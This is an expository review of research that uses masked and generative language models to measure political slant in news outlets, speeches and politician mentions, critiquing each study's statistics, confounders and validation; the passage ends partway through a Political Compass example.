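A claim about a newspaper's slant is easier to check than a claim about what the public thinks, because anyone can read the newspaper's articles. Guo, Ma and Vosoughi trained a separate masked language model on each of ten American news outlets and used the models' predictions to identify which outlets wrote about a topic in similar ways. They published the method in a short paper in May 2022, *Measuring Media Bias via Masked Language Modeling*, and in a fuller one, *Capturing Topic Framing via Masked Language Modeling*, which they presented that December and put online in February 2023.

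Guo and colleagues' method does better than chance at reproducing readers' judgements of five outlets. Its advantage over a simpler method is too small to trust, and it agrees only weakly with two outside measures of all ten outlets. These results support a weaker claim than the "high reliability" stated in both abstracts.

### From articles to a ranking

The study uses 531,398 passages on five politically divisive topics. All ten models start from the same base model, so any differences between them come only from the passages and from chance in training.

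The researchers then created blanks for the models to fill. They wrote some by hand, as short templates in several grammatical patterns. "Health care reform is [blank]" and "Is health care reform [blank]?" would be examples of two patterns. They produced others automatically by hiding words in sentences from the articles. Writing blanks by hand lets researchers target the topic directly, but in their own wording. Hiding words automatically keeps the language of the news, although many of the hidden words have nothing to do with slant.

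Every model fills the same blanks, and its probabilities for the candidate words form a long list of numbers, called a vector. After normalisation, Guo and colleagues compare two outlets by the cosine distance between their vectors:

distance(A, B) = 1 − (A · B) / (|A| |B|)

Here A · B is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |A| is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. The distance is 0 if one vector is a multiple of the other, and it grows as the two models favour different words.

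An invented example shows why normalisation matters at this step. Suppose the vectors have three entries: the probability of "the" in one blank, and the probabilities of "affordable" and "costly" in another. Outlet A's model gives 0.99, 0.03 and 0.01, and Outlet B's gives 0.99, 0.01 and 0.03. The probabilities of both adjectives differ by a factor of three, yet the cosine distance between the vectors is only 0.0004, because the large, identical probability of "the" dominates the calculation. If the base model gives 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01, dividing by its figures turns the vectors into (1, 3, 1) and (1, 1, 3), and the distance rises to 0.36.

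Finally, the method takes each outlet in turn and ranks the others from nearest to farthest. These rankings show how similar the outlets are, but not which lean further left or right. Two newspapers equally far from a centrist one may lie on the same side of it or on opposite sides. To order outlets from left to right, a researcher has to start from one already known to sit at one end and assume that distance from it reflects only politics.

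### Counting pairs

Guo and colleagues score these rankings with Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree by looking at every pair of items:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose readers judge outlet B the most similar to outlet A, followed by C, D and E, while the model's order is B, D, C, E. Four outlets form six pairs. The two rankings disagree only about C and D, so five pairs match and one does not, and tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that match is (1 + tau) / 2. An average tau of 0.53 on lists of four therefore means that about 4.6 of the six pairs match, compared with an average of 3 for random lists.

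Chance agreement is a serious concern with short lists. Four outlets can be ordered in 24 ways, and four of those orders match a given reference on at least five of the six pairs, so a random order has a tau of 0.67 or higher one time in six. The standard deviation of tau for random lists of four is 0.49. Averaging over many lists reduces this variation, but the lists in this study are not independent, since the distance between two outlets is used in the rankings for both.

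### Agreement with five student raters

For the main test, five students judged five of the outlets, which gives a list of four others for each outlet. The method's agreement with the students was 0.22 without normalisation, 0.42 when divided by the base model, and 0.44 when divided by a model trained on all the outlets together. Normalisation therefore raised the number of pairs ordered as the students ordered them from about 3.7 out of six to about 4.3. Guessing would get 3, so the margin over chance roughly doubled. This is the largest effect in the study, and the arithmetic of the cosine gives a good reason to expect it.

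The comparison with a rival method is less persuasive. Guo and colleagues used a source classifier, a model trained to identify which outlet a passage came from. Outlets that the classifier often confuses can be treated as similar, without using blanks or word probabilities. The table gives the agreement with the students for three base models, ordered by score.

| Base model | Masked-word method | Source classifier | Extra pairs in the right order, out of 6 |
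|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Highest-scoring | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The masked-word method scores higher than the classifier in every comparison, which is some evidence in its favor. But the choice of base model affects scores more than the choice of method does. Switching from the lowest-scoring model to the highest-scoring one adds 0.14 to the masked-word score and 0.19 to the classifier's. The masked-word method's lead is also smallest with the model on which both methods score highest, at 0.6 of a pair out of the 30 pairs in a full set of five lists.

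The average score of 0.53 is probably not luck. If the five lists were independent, their average under random ordering would have a standard deviation of about 0.22, and 0.53 is more than twice that. So the predictions carry some information about which outlets these readers found alike, but it is much less clear whether they carry more than a source classifier does.

### Ten outlets and two outside measures

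Guo and colleagues also compared their rankings of all ten outlets with Pew Research Center's data on the politics of each outlet's audience and with ratings from AllSides, a company that places news sources on a scale from left to right. Each outlet has a list ranking the other nine, which gives 36 pairs to compare. The average agreement, measured by tau, was about 0.15 to 0.18. A tau of 0.17 means that about 21 pairs are in the right order, while a random list would average 18.

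This weak agreement may still be more than chance. Kendall's tau for a random ordering of nine outlets has a standard deviation of 0.27, so the average over ten independent random orderings would fall within about 0.08 of zero most of the time. But getting three more pairs out of 36 in the right order than expected by chance is of little use to anyone who wants to know where a particular outlet stands.

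Part of the shortfall comes from the reference rankings themselves. Two of those in the study order only 27 of 36 pairs the same way, a rank correlation of about 0.5, so a method that reproduced one of them perfectly would still score only about 0.5 against the other. AllSides sorts outlets into five categories, so some of the ten must share a rating, and tied pairs have no order for a model to match. Pew's figures describe audiences rather than articles. Both measures cover an outlet's whole output, while the models were trained on five topics.

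These explanations don't fully account for the gap between the two tests, since 0.17 is far below 0.5. Much of it is more likely due to ten outlets being harder to rank than five. Five well-separated outlets are easy to put in order, but a group of ten probably includes several large mainstream organisations that sit close together, so small errors in the distances can reorder them. If so, the method can distinguish outlets that differ a great deal, but those are the ones readers least need help telling apart.

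### Settings chosen after the scores were known

The method has several adjustable parts, including the template pattern, the form of normalisation and the base model. Guo and colleagues chose among the options using the same human judgements they then used to score the method. This inflates the result, because the best of several noisy scores is usually best partly by luck. If six options were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score would be about 0.06 too high on average. That is more than the method's lead of 0.04 with the highest-scoring base model.

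Guo and colleagues trained with a single random seed, so their study doesn't show how large the chance variation is. The seed determines, among other things, the order of the passages and which words are hidden, and a different seed would give somewhat different models and distances. The standard deviations they report describe the spread of scores within one set of trained models, and they are large compared with the gaps between methods.

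The text describes questions as the best template pattern, but the headline figures appear to match the appendix rows for statements. This may be a slip in the text that doesn't affect the numbers, but anyone who wants to repeat the study can't be sure which setting produced the main result.

A researcher could have solved the first problem with little extra work by fixing every setting on three of the five topics and reporting the scores on the other two. *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (Sobhy, 2026), an audit of French headlines, took more care. Sobhy trained classifiers to detect charged wording and applied them to 902,111 headlines from 25 outlets. Sobhy set the classifiers' thresholds on a validation set kept apart from the test headlines, compared models over three seeds, and had two outsiders label 499 headlines without seeing the labels that the language models had assigned.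 This last check revealed a weakness in the language models' labels. They caught 98% of the headlines in which the two people saw at least one of the wording devices, but the people agreed with only about 65% of the headlines that the models flagged.

### Blanks with only one plausible answer

The individual blanks that Guo and colleagues examined in their error analysis help explain why so much of the signal is weak. One example is "beautiful and very [blank] health care". Grammar allows both "affordable" and "expensive", so models trained on different outlets could disagree. But "beautiful and very" makes a flattering adjective the natural choice whatever the outlet thinks of the policy, unless the model's training text used the phrase mockingly.

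At the other extreme, grammar or common knowledge determines the missing word, as in the blank before "affordable care act". Likewise, a model trained on any American outlet will predict "Obama" after "Barack". Supporters and opponents write the same words in these places, so no amount of training text would make the predictions differ for political reasons.

Normalisation reduces the damage from such blanks but doesn't eliminate it. If every model gives "the" the same probability as the base model does, its entry is 1 in every vector. The two adjectives in the invented example above, taken alone, put the outlets at a distance of 0.4. Adding eight entries of 1 to each vector reduces the distance to 0.22, and adding ninety reduces it to 0.04, so outlets that disagree sharply look almost the same. In practice, the extra entries will vary slightly around 1 depending on the training run, and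 when the real differences are this small, that random variation can change the ranking.

The obvious remedy is to discard blanks where the base model already assigns nearly all the probability to one word, or where all the outlets' models make the same prediction. Neither step requires human judgements. A researcher could go further and keep only blanks that call for an adjective or a verb, but that brings back some of the subjective choice that selecting blanks automatically was meant to avoid.

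### House style and the choice of stories

The distance between two models reflects every consistent difference between the texts they were trained on. Outlets differ in their style guides, favourite phrases, ways of introducing quotations and typical article lengths. Two tabloids with opposite politics may share more of these habits than a tabloid and a broadsheet that endorse the same candidates.

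Evidence from classifiers suggests that house style is easy for a model to pick up and hard to separate from ideology. *We Can Detect Your Bias* (2020) trained BERT to classify news articles as left, centre or right. The model did much better on articles from outlets in its training data than on articles from new outlets, where its accuracy was only 36.75%, barely above chance. A BERT trained to identify which of 73 outlets an article came from was right 80.12% of the time. The ideology classifier seems to have largely learned to recognise outlets and recall their labels. Training designed to remove clues to the outlet raised accuracy on new outlets to only 46.22%.

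Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026) had more success in a later study, *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*. They collected 182,538 news articles that American politicians had shared on Twitter and trained RoBERTa to predict the party of the politician who shared each one. To test whether the model was merely recognising outlets, they compared two ways of dividing the data. Accuracy averaged 83.1% when articles from the same outlet could appear in both the training and test sets, and 76.9% when each outlet appeared in only one of them, against 50% for guessing. The drop is modest and could be due to chance (p = 0.139), so most of what the model learned carries over to outlets that were not in its training data.

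No comparable test exists for the masked-word rankings. In the short paper, Guo and colleagues report that models trained on one topic can be applied to other topics with little drop in performance, and they take this as a sign that the method is general. This could happen because an outlet's politics colour everything it covers, but it could equally happen because the models learned house style, which stays the same from topic to topic. Training on sports reports would help to decide between these explanations, since slant could hardly be the reason if the resulting distances matched the students' judgements just as well.

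The choice of stories is a different kind of confounder, because it may be part of slant. Suppose one outlet covers immigration mainly through crime and another mainly through court rulings. Their models will fill blanks about immigrants differently even if every sentence in both is neutral. Sobhy measured wording and story choice separately in the French headlines, scoring how far each outlet departed from the average in its charged wording and in the kinds of story it ran. The correlation between the two scores was 0.736, which leaves nearly half of the variation in one unexplained by the other. Four in five headlines from one far-right aggregator in the sample, for instance, were crime stories about identifiable social groups. A single cosine distance combines wording and story choice, so a reader cannot tell from it which one accounts for the distance between two outlets.

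### Variation within an outlet

Ranking outlets also assumes that each outlet has one position. In *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) scored about a million articles that roughly 100 American outlets published online in 2019, and found that 70% of the variation in slant was within outlets. Opinion pieces and national news were much more slanted than local or international news.

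In the masked-word method, each outlet's model depends on which of the outlet's passages it is trained on. If one outlet's passages on health care come mostly from columnists and another's from reporters, part of the distance between the two models comes from the difference between columns and reports. Matching the outlets by type of article before training would remove that part.

Individual journalists also affect the slant of news coverage. Boxell and colleagues applied their classifier to more than 9 million newspaper articles and followed journalists who changed jobs. On average, a journalist's slant moved 77% of the way from the old outlet's average to the new one's. The outlet therefore has a strong influence, but journalists also bring some of their slant with them, whether through political preference, contacts or a beat. Slant also varies within television networks. Dutta, Hosseinmardi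 and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, scored American broadcasts from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). Within Fox News, *Hannity* averaged 84.6 and *Special Report* 68.1.

Outlets' slant also changes over time. By Dutta and colleagues' measure, MSNBC's average fell from 46.1 in 2013–2016 to 34.3 in 2017–2020, while CNN's fell from 50.2 to 42.0. Boxell and colleagues found that *USA Today* was close to *The Washington Post* in 2013 and level with *The Wall Street Journal* after the 2016 election. A model trained on several years of articles averages over such changes, so its ranking may not be correct for any single year.

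### What researchers have done since

Nobody appears to have repeated the ten-outlet ranking with new training runs or new raters. The idea of training one model per source did spread, though the two studies described here don't rank news outlets. In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) trained models on tweets by committed partisans of each American party and compared the models' responses with a national survey about public figures and groups. The models matched the survey far better than several baseline methods did. *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models* (2023) cites Guo and colleagues as the most closely related work and applies the approach to online communities. It judges each model by the sentiment and toxicity of the text it generates, and includes the base model for comparison.

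The closest successor that still uses blanks is the coronavirus study of four outlets by Chu and colleagues. They report the correlation with survey answers separately for each outlet's model, with 0.541 for the one trained on *New York Times* web articles and 0.384 for the Fox News model. The two confidence intervals overlap widely, but they suggest that the difference arises because 59% of the *Times* audience got their news mainly from the web, compared with 22% of the Fox audience. These correlations measure how well a model predicts which answers were popular among one outlet's audience, not whether it places the outlets in the right order.

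To measure slant itself, researchers have mostly used models that rate articles directly. Boxell and colleagues use a masked language model, RoBERTa, but train it to classify text rather than fill in blanks. They compared its output with an earlier set of human ratings, using only those from people who had not seen the outlet's name, and it tracked these ratings more closely than two simpler text methods did. But when they used it to divide articles into a more Republican half and a more Democratic half, it placed only a little over 70% of the clearly partisan articles correctly.

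Braghieri and colleagues trained a larger model on 3,033 articles that experts had rated from −3 to 3. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.711 with the experts' ratings on articles held back from training. Its average scores for each outlet correlated at 0.87 with an established measure based on who shares the outlet's stories on Facebook. This is a Pearson correlation, which runs higher than Kendall's tau for the same data, and it would correspond to a tau of about 0.67 if both measures were normally distributed. The comparison with the masked-word method's 0.17 is rough, because ordering about 100 outlets from left to right is a different task from ranking nine by similarity, and a sample that includes more extreme outlets is easier to order. But the 0.87 correlation shows that a measure based on text can agree closely with one based on audiences, so the audience data alone cannot explain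 the masked-word method's weak result.

Dutta and colleagues used no training for the first stage, instead asking GPT-4o to rate transcripts in segments of about 800 words. On 250 segments, its ratings correlated at 0.92 with the average of three trained raters, and it agreed with individual raters about as well as they agreed with one another. A method trained on phrases from congressional speeches correlated at only 0.225 on the same segments, despite reaching 0.85 on the speeches themselves. Another measure based on word choice reached 0.819, so such methods can work, but a model of partisan language may fail badly on a new kind of text. The main findings held up with four other language models of differing political leanings. However, transcripts often name the host or the station, and a model that recognises them could rate their reputation instead of the words. Agreement was just as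 high for segments broadcast after GPT-4o's training data ended, which rules out memory of those particular broadcasts but not knowledge of the programme.

Direct ratings show the direction of slant, apply to single articles, and can be checked against a human reading of the same text. The masked-word method needs no ratings to train on and shows which words separate two outlets, so it may be useful for exploring a topic on which nobody has collected judgements. Researchers can also trace its output back to the articles. Chu and colleagues did this for a sentence that calls the coronavirus outbreak only a "minor" threat to Americans' health. The word "minor" was more probable in the Fox model than in the CNN model. They retrieved the ten most similar sentences from each outlet's articles and marked whether each one agreed that the threat was minor. More of the Fox sentences agreed, including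 one stating that most people have only mild or moderate symptoms.

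## What do masked predictions reveal about how politicians and groups are described?

A distance between two outlets combines every topic and person they cover, whereas a probe about a named politician or group measures only which words a model links to that target. But a name can suggest gender, nationality and age as well as party, and if the person is famous, the model has also learned from thousands of sentences about their career. Researchers have tried several designs to separate these influences, but only some of them measure political speech rather than just the model.

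### Words next to a politician's name

The largest study of this kind is *Quantifying gender bias towards politicians in cross-lingual language models* (Stańczak, Ray Choudhury and colleagues, 2023). It took the names of about 250,000 politicians from Wikidata and had language models fill in a blank next to each one, with no surrounding sentence, as in "[blank] Narendra Modi". It covered seven languages and kept only adjectives and verbs. For English, it used the 20 most likely adjectives and 20 most likely verbs for each name.

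They left out the sentence because its wording can determine the model's prediction. Spanish has two verbs for "to be", for example, and "Obama está bueno" implies that Obama is good-looking, not that he is good. In an earlier version of the paper, *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021), the team also rejected putting names into real sentences because the other words would influence the prediction. However, a name with one blank beside it gives the model very little context, and some of the results look like noise. For instance, the English models linked "stormy" and "translucent" to women.

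To compare genders, Stańczak and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, gender) = log ( P(word | gender) / P(word) )

A value of zero means that the models generate the word as often for politicians of that gender as for all politicians. These are some of the values for English:

| Word | PMI with women | PMI with men |
|---|---|---|
| blonde | 1.7 | −2.2 |
| divorced | 1.5 | −2.4 |
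| pregnant | 1.4 | −2.5 |
| bolshevik | −3.1 | 0.1 |
| capitalist | −3.4 | 0.2 |

The positive scores for men are small because about 82% of the politicians with English names in the data are men. A word that the models generate only for men is therefore 1/0.82 times as common for men as for everyone, which gives a maximum PMI of 0.2. The same calculation for women gives a maximum of 1.7, so "blonde" and "capitalist" are about equally one-sided. Stańczak and colleagues conclude from low scores in a related model that words associated with men are often used for women too, but the imbalance in the data may also explain part of that result.

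Associating women with looks and marital status, and men with ideology, fits a familiar stereotype, but gender alone may not explain the contrast. "Bolshevik" probably appears next to men's names because nearly all prominent Bolsheviks were men.

The results for sentiment are harder to interpret. In English, the words for men were more often negative than the words for women, while in most of the other languages the reverse was true. But the positive English words for women include "beautiful", "lovely" and "sweet", which are not obviously compliments for a politician. *Quantifying gender biases towards politicians on Reddit* (Marjanovic, Stańczak and Augenstein, 2022), which looks for bias directly in 10 million comments instead of probing a model, lists seemingly positive sentiment as a possible form of benevolent sexism. The sorting of words into positive and negative is also rough, since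 the negative words for men include "first" and "great".

The choice of model affects how negative the predicted words are at least as much as gender does. In the baseline estimates for English, 39.0% of the adjectives most typical of men were negative, compared with 28.4% for women, a gap of about 11 percentage points. For men, the negative share was about 20 points higher with XLNet than with RoBERTa. Stańczak and colleagues found that larger models were not generally more biased, but the negative share for men was about 10 points higher with the largest version of ALBERT than with the smallest, with no significant change for women.

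The study lacks a comparison with people who are not politicians. Stańczak and colleagues assume that the models encountered each name in training, because every politician in the data has a Wikipedia page. But for an obscure mayor, a model may have little information beyond a first name that suggests a woman. If "blonde" is just as likely beside the names of female dentists, the result concerns women in general. The team repeated the analysis for the most popular politicians, for those from countries where the language is official, and for those born before and after the baby boom. They report no significant patterns, which leaves unclear whether the main gender differences appeared within each group.

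### When a first name belongs to someone famous

First names are a particular problem because one famous person can dominate what a model learns about a name many people share. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) gave several models text ending in a first name and recorded the most likely next word. The table shows the results for GPT2-XL, a generative model trained on web pages.

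| First name and predicted surname | Name alone | "A new report from CNN says that ..." | "I want to introduce you to my best friend, ..." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 70.8% | 99.0% | 34.1% |
| Hillary Clinton | 80.9% | 91.6% | 46.5% |
| Bernie Sanders | 66.8% | 95.9% | 24.9% |

Expecting "Trump" after "Donald" makes sense in a news report, but much less when someone is introducing a friend, since Donald was the 15th most common male name in the 1990 US census. By contrast, the model gave no particular person more than about 2% probability after "Robert" alone, but after the CNN prompt it predicted "Mueller", the special counsel, with 82.2% probability.

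An invented calculation shows how this could distort a probe. Suppose that a model gives "dishonest" a probability of 0.05 in sentences about Donald Trump and 0.01 in sentences about any other Donald. Suppose also that in "My best friend Donald is [blank]" it mixes the two in proportion to the chance that the name means Trump, and take the 34.1% from the table as that chance:

0.341 × 0.05 + 0.659 × 0.01 = 0.024

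The probability of "dishonest" would be 0.01 for a friend whose name has no famous bearer. It is more than twice that for an ordinary Donald, even though the sentence has nothing to do with politics. It rises to almost 0.05 in a news sentence, where the chance that the name refers to the famous Donald is 99%. A real model does not calculate an explicit average like this, and the surname probability is only a rough guide to the weights in that average. Shwartz and colleagues treat the surname probability as a lower bound, because people also write about Hillary Clinton simply as "Hillary".

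The effect on tone varies by model. Shwartz and colleagues had each model write 50 continuations of "[name] is a" for every name and scored how negative they were. With the medium-sized GPT2, "Donald" scored 0.629, far above the average of 0.350 for all names (standard deviation 0.079). With GPT2-XL, the most negative name was "Alice" at 0.620, ahead of "Donald" at 0.546. A high negativity score for a first name therefore doesn't show by itself that the name's association with a politician caused it.

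Masked models have the same weakness. The team tested versions of RoBERTa fine-tuned to answer questions, using 26 short passages about two people. They swapped the two names and counted how often the answer changed. For the large RoBERTa, it changed 9.8% of the time overall, but 34.6% of the time when one of the names was "Hillary". After training on a different task, in which names are interchangeable, the overall figure was 2.5%, so further training can weaken the effect. It does not always do so. Field and Tsvetkov (2019) found that a model's representation of a well-known person can be biased towards its original training text even when the researcher wants to study another text.

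These associations may be what a researcher studying Trump wants to measure, but they are a nuisance in a study of a county official called Donald, or in a comparison of candidates whose first names differ in fame. Using full names helps, although an unknown politician's full name still contains the first name.

### Hiding the group in real speeches

If a name brings unwanted associations, researchers can hide it. Card, Chang and colleagues (2022) did this in *Computational analysis of 140 years of US political speeches* to measure dehumanising language about immigrants. They identified about 200,000 speeches on immigration among more than 17 million given in the US Congress since 1880. They then replaced each mention of immigrants with a blank, as in "the tendency of [blank] to flock together", and had BERT predict the missing word.

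They did not expect BERT to recover the original word. Instead, they added up the probabilities of all the words in a category such as animals:

score(sentence, category) = Σ P(w | sentence with the mention hidden), where the sum runs over every word w in the category

They used six categories from earlier writing on immigration: animals, cargo, disease, floods or tides, machines, and vermin. A sentence gets a high score for cargo if its wording would suit cargo. For example, one speaker compared a bill against "the dumping of manufactured products" with stopping "the dumping of undesirable [blank] into this country". A list of insulting words would miss this sentence because the speaker never calls anybody cargo.

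Card and colleagues used BERT as released, with no further training on speeches, so an invented template such as "Immigrants are [blank]" would have returned the same answer for Democrats and Republicans. They instead applied the model to sentences from each party's speeches, so any difference between the parties has to come from the speeches. Using one model also avoids the chance differences that arise when researchers train a separate model for each party. Because the mention of the group is hidden, BERT's own associations with a word such as "Mexicans" cannot raise the score directly, although the rest of the sentence may still reveal the group.

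To compare parties, the team divided the average score for Republicans by the average for Democrats, took the logarithm, and tested whether the difference could be due to chance. Over the past two decades, Republicans used statistically significantly more dehumanising metaphors overall and in most categories. These metaphors were also slightly but significantly more common for Chinese than European immigrants in the decades before the First World War, and for Mexican than European immigrants today. With so many mentions, even a small difference can be significant, so these results are stronger evidence of the direction of the gaps than of their importance.

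As a check, three members of the team read a sample of the sentences with the mention hidden and judged whether an animal word could plausibly fill the blank. They agreed reasonably well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement), and their ratings correlated at 0.73 with the logarithm of BERT's probabilities. This is good evidence that BERT's probabilities reflect how well an animal word would suit a sentence. But the raters were also coauthors, and they checked only one of the six categories.

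The check also used logarithms, but the comparison of parties averages the raw probabilities, so a few extreme sentences have a lot of influence. If 99 sentences score 0.001 and one scores 0.5, that one sentence makes up over 80% of the total. Repeating the comparison with average logarithms would show whether the party gap depends on a small number of speeches.

A larger concern is that a sentence may suit cargo without being dehumanising. A senator who describes criminals "smuggling" people across the border is using the ordinary word for a crime, yet "smuggling [blank]" would suit cargo very well. If Republicans talk more about border crime, they may score higher for that reason alone. As with "stop the steal" in the YouTube comments, the wording alone does not show whether the speaker approves. "The herding of these [blank] into stockades", one of the team's own examples of the animal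 metaphor, could easily come from someone protesting against it. Because the sentences come from real speeches, raters could settle such cases by reading the whole speech and judging the speaker's attitude.

### Who has power in immigration news

A sentence can also imply that one person or group has power over another. In "The crowd approves the leader", the leader needs the crowd's approval, whereas "The crowd hails the leader" suggests that the leader is above the crowd. In *Probing Power by Prompting*, Khanehzar, Cohn and colleagues (2023) tested whether masked models pick up this difference. They followed each sentence with "The leader has [blank] power than the crowd" and compared the probabilities of "more" and "less".

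Since a model may associate leaders with power whatever the verb, the team tested the verbs with 16 common first names instead, in all 240 ordered pairs. They used two wordings of the second sentence and subtracted the model's log-probability for each answer without the first sentence. The resulting score should depend mostly on the verb. To validate the scores, they compared them with human labels for 300 verbs.

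The released models did badly. On macro F1, a measure of accuracy that weights both answers equally, ALBERT scored about 60 out of 100 and RoBERTa 26, while random guessing scored 48. After training on just 100 labelled verbs, RoBERTa reached 78.7 on the other 200, and 77.2 when it had to be right with both wordings. The researchers needed the labelled verbs to discover that the template's original answers were close to worthless, because the template itself looked sensible. After the training, the prediction for the blank is a classifier's output and no longer shows what the model learned from pretraining.

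Khanehzar and colleagues then applied the trained model to American news articles about immigration. Each time immigrants were the subject or object of a verb, they scored +1 if the verb gave them more power than the other side and −1 if it gave them less. Immigrants appeared weakest in articles that opposed immigration, and somewhat stronger in neutral and supportive ones. Immigration agencies appeared more powerful than immigrants throughout. The verbs "arrest" and "deport" appeared with these agencies 1.8 times as often in anti-immigration articles as in pro-immigration ones.

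Describing a group as powerful is different from approving of it. "Immigrants overwhelm the guards" gives immigrants power but portrays them negatively, while "immigrants comply with federal laws" gives them little power but reflects well on them. The human labels also cover only isolated verbs, and nobody checked the scores for whole articles. As with the outlet rankings, the choice of stories may explain part of the difference. Comparing articles about the same arrest would help separate the effect of story choice from that of wording.

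### Swapping politicians' names in the same sentence

Name substitution does the opposite, keeping the sentence and changing the name. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news. They asked seven generative models, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen, whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative towards the politician. Across six languages, this produced nearly 25 million answers.

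The team removed sentences that would become false or absurd with another name, such as one that mentions "IMF director Christine Lagarde". They also wrote a male and a female version of each remaining sentence. The sentiment should then depend on the sentence alone, and any change from name to name is an error. They measure this with entropy, which is zero when every name gets the same label and grows as the labels become more mixed:

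inconsistency = (1/m) Σ H(Yᵢ)

Here m is the number of sentences and H(Yᵢ) is the entropy of the labels for sentence i across all the names. If a model labels a sentence negative for 90% of the names and neutral for 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. The measure does not show which names get the less common label, so a model that makes mistakes at random could have the same score as one that makes them only about conservatives. The team therefore also compared average sentiment by political alignment.

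Every combination of model and language showed some inconsistency. On average, the models gave more positive labels to politicians of the left, centre-left and centre, and more negative ones to those of the right and far right. The differences were larger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and generally increased with model size.

The inclusion of Adolf Hitler in the list of names does not explain the result. His average of −0.81 was far below Donald Trump's −0.23 or Marine Le Pen's −0.28, but if the eight political groups are about the same size, each has around 165 members, so his score lowers the far-right average by only about 0.005. The significance tests also compare ranks, which limits the influence of extreme values.

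The wording of the prompt is a more serious concern. It includes nine labelled examples, and the only one about a far-right politician is a sentence on Le Pen labelled "negative". Angela Merkel appears three times, once as positive and twice as negative. The examples could push the models towards negative labels for Le Pen and politicians like her. Using invented names would remove this doubt. The published significance tests for GPT-4o-mini also contain a mistake, since the figures for English and Chinese are identical in every cell. This matters because those figures are an exception to the general pattern and show the far right rated significantly better than the right.

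As a control, the study replaced each politician's name with one GPT-4 invented to suit the same gender, birth year and country. With these names, the differences between political groups largely disappeared, inconsistency fell, and the labels became slightly more accurate. Some smaller differences remained. Female names averaged +0.03 and male names −0.01, and the models rated Russian and other non-Western names lower. Real names therefore have a much larger effect than the demographic clues they contain.

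### Separating party from fame, gender, nationality and office

The control group supports the claim that the models respond to who the politicians are. This is weaker than Elbouanani and colleagues' conclusion that political attributes are the main source of the bias. Replacing "Marine Le Pen" with an invented French woman's name removes her party, but also her fame, her record in office and any scandals, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

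Gender is the easiest factor to account for. Men make up 75% of the sample and 90% of the far right. Invented male names score 0.04 lower than invented female names, so the extra men would lower the far-right average by about 0.006 (0.15 × 0.04) compared with the whole sample, which is too little to matter much. A more precise method would subtract the score of each politician's invented counterpart from the politician's own score and then compare parties. This would remove the effects of gender, age and nationality for each politician, as far as the invented names match. Because parties with the same label differ between countries, the method would also need to compare politicians only with others from their own country.

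Fame is harder to account for, because the researchers chose the politicians whom the news mentions most, and people become famous for different reasons. A moderate may be well known for running a ministry and a radical for a court case. Matching politicians on the number of mentions would help, but the reasons for their fame could still differ. A researcher could also check whether the gap between parties grows with fame. If a model has learned its associations from text about particular people, there should be almost no gap between parties for backbenchers who rarely appear in its training text.

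Party and office often go together, so similar labels for two politicians could reflect either. Elbouanani and colleagues found that the models labeled Pedro Sánchez and Olaf Scholz very similarly (0.92, where 1 is the maximum), as they did Joe Biden and Kamala Harris (0.90). They suggest shared politics as a reason in both cases. But Sánchez and Scholz both led governments in the European Union, and Biden and Harris served in the same administration. A better test would compare Scholz with a conservative chancellor and with a Social Democrat who never held high office. If his labels were closer to the chancellor's, office would be the more likely explanation.

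Another way to isolate the effect of party is to give an invented politician different party labels. A probe could use "Anna Miller, a Republican senator" and "Anna Miller, a Democratic senator" in otherwise identical sentences, so any difference in the predictions would come from the label. This would not show how a model treats real Republicans, but the results could be compared with those for real politicians' names. If the label made little difference while real names made a large one, the model would be responding mainly to individuals.

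Matching cannot remove the effect of a politician's actions on the scores, and whether that effect should be removed depends on the purpose. A sentiment classifier is supposed to measure what a sentence expresses, so even Hitler's name should not change the score. If the purpose is to learn how writers regard a politician, a low score may accurately describe what they wrote.

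## Can a blank in a questionnaire reveal a model's own political leaning?

Most of the studies so far use a model to learn about text, such as viewers' comments, news articles or speeches. Other researchers test the model's own political leaning by giving it a political questionnaire with a blank in place of the answer. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) used this approach, which many later studies follow, on masked and generative models. They showed that further training on partisan text can greatly change a masked model's answers. Their results are much weaker evidence that a masked model has a leaning of its own, because a model that filled in "agree" for every statement would also score as socially conservative.

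### From ten words to a position on two axes

The Political Compass is an online test of 62 statements, such as "The rich are too highly taxed" and "All authority should be questioned." People rate each statement on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree." The website turns their answers into an economic score, from −10 (left) to 10 (right), and a social score, from −10 (liberal or libertarian) to 10 (conservative or authoritarian).

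For masked models, Feng and colleagues placed each statement in this template:

"Please respond to the following statement: [statement] I [blank] with this statement."

They took the ten most likely words for the blank and added up the probabilities of those on an agree list and those on a disagree list. The agree list has 24 words, four forms each of "agree", "support", "believe", "accept", "approve" and "endorse". The disagree list has 22, all forms of "disagree", "oppose", "deny", "refuse", "reject" and "disapprove". The answer is "agree" or "disagree" depending on which list has the larger total, and "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" if the totals differ by more than 0.3.

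Suppose a model fills the blank after "Good parents sometimes have to spank their children" with these invented probabilities:

| Word | Probability | List |
|---|---|---|
| agree | 0.30 | agree |
| disagree | 0.12 | disagree |
| agreed | 0.02 | agree |
| disagreed | 0.01 | disagree |
| six other words | 0.25 in total | neither |

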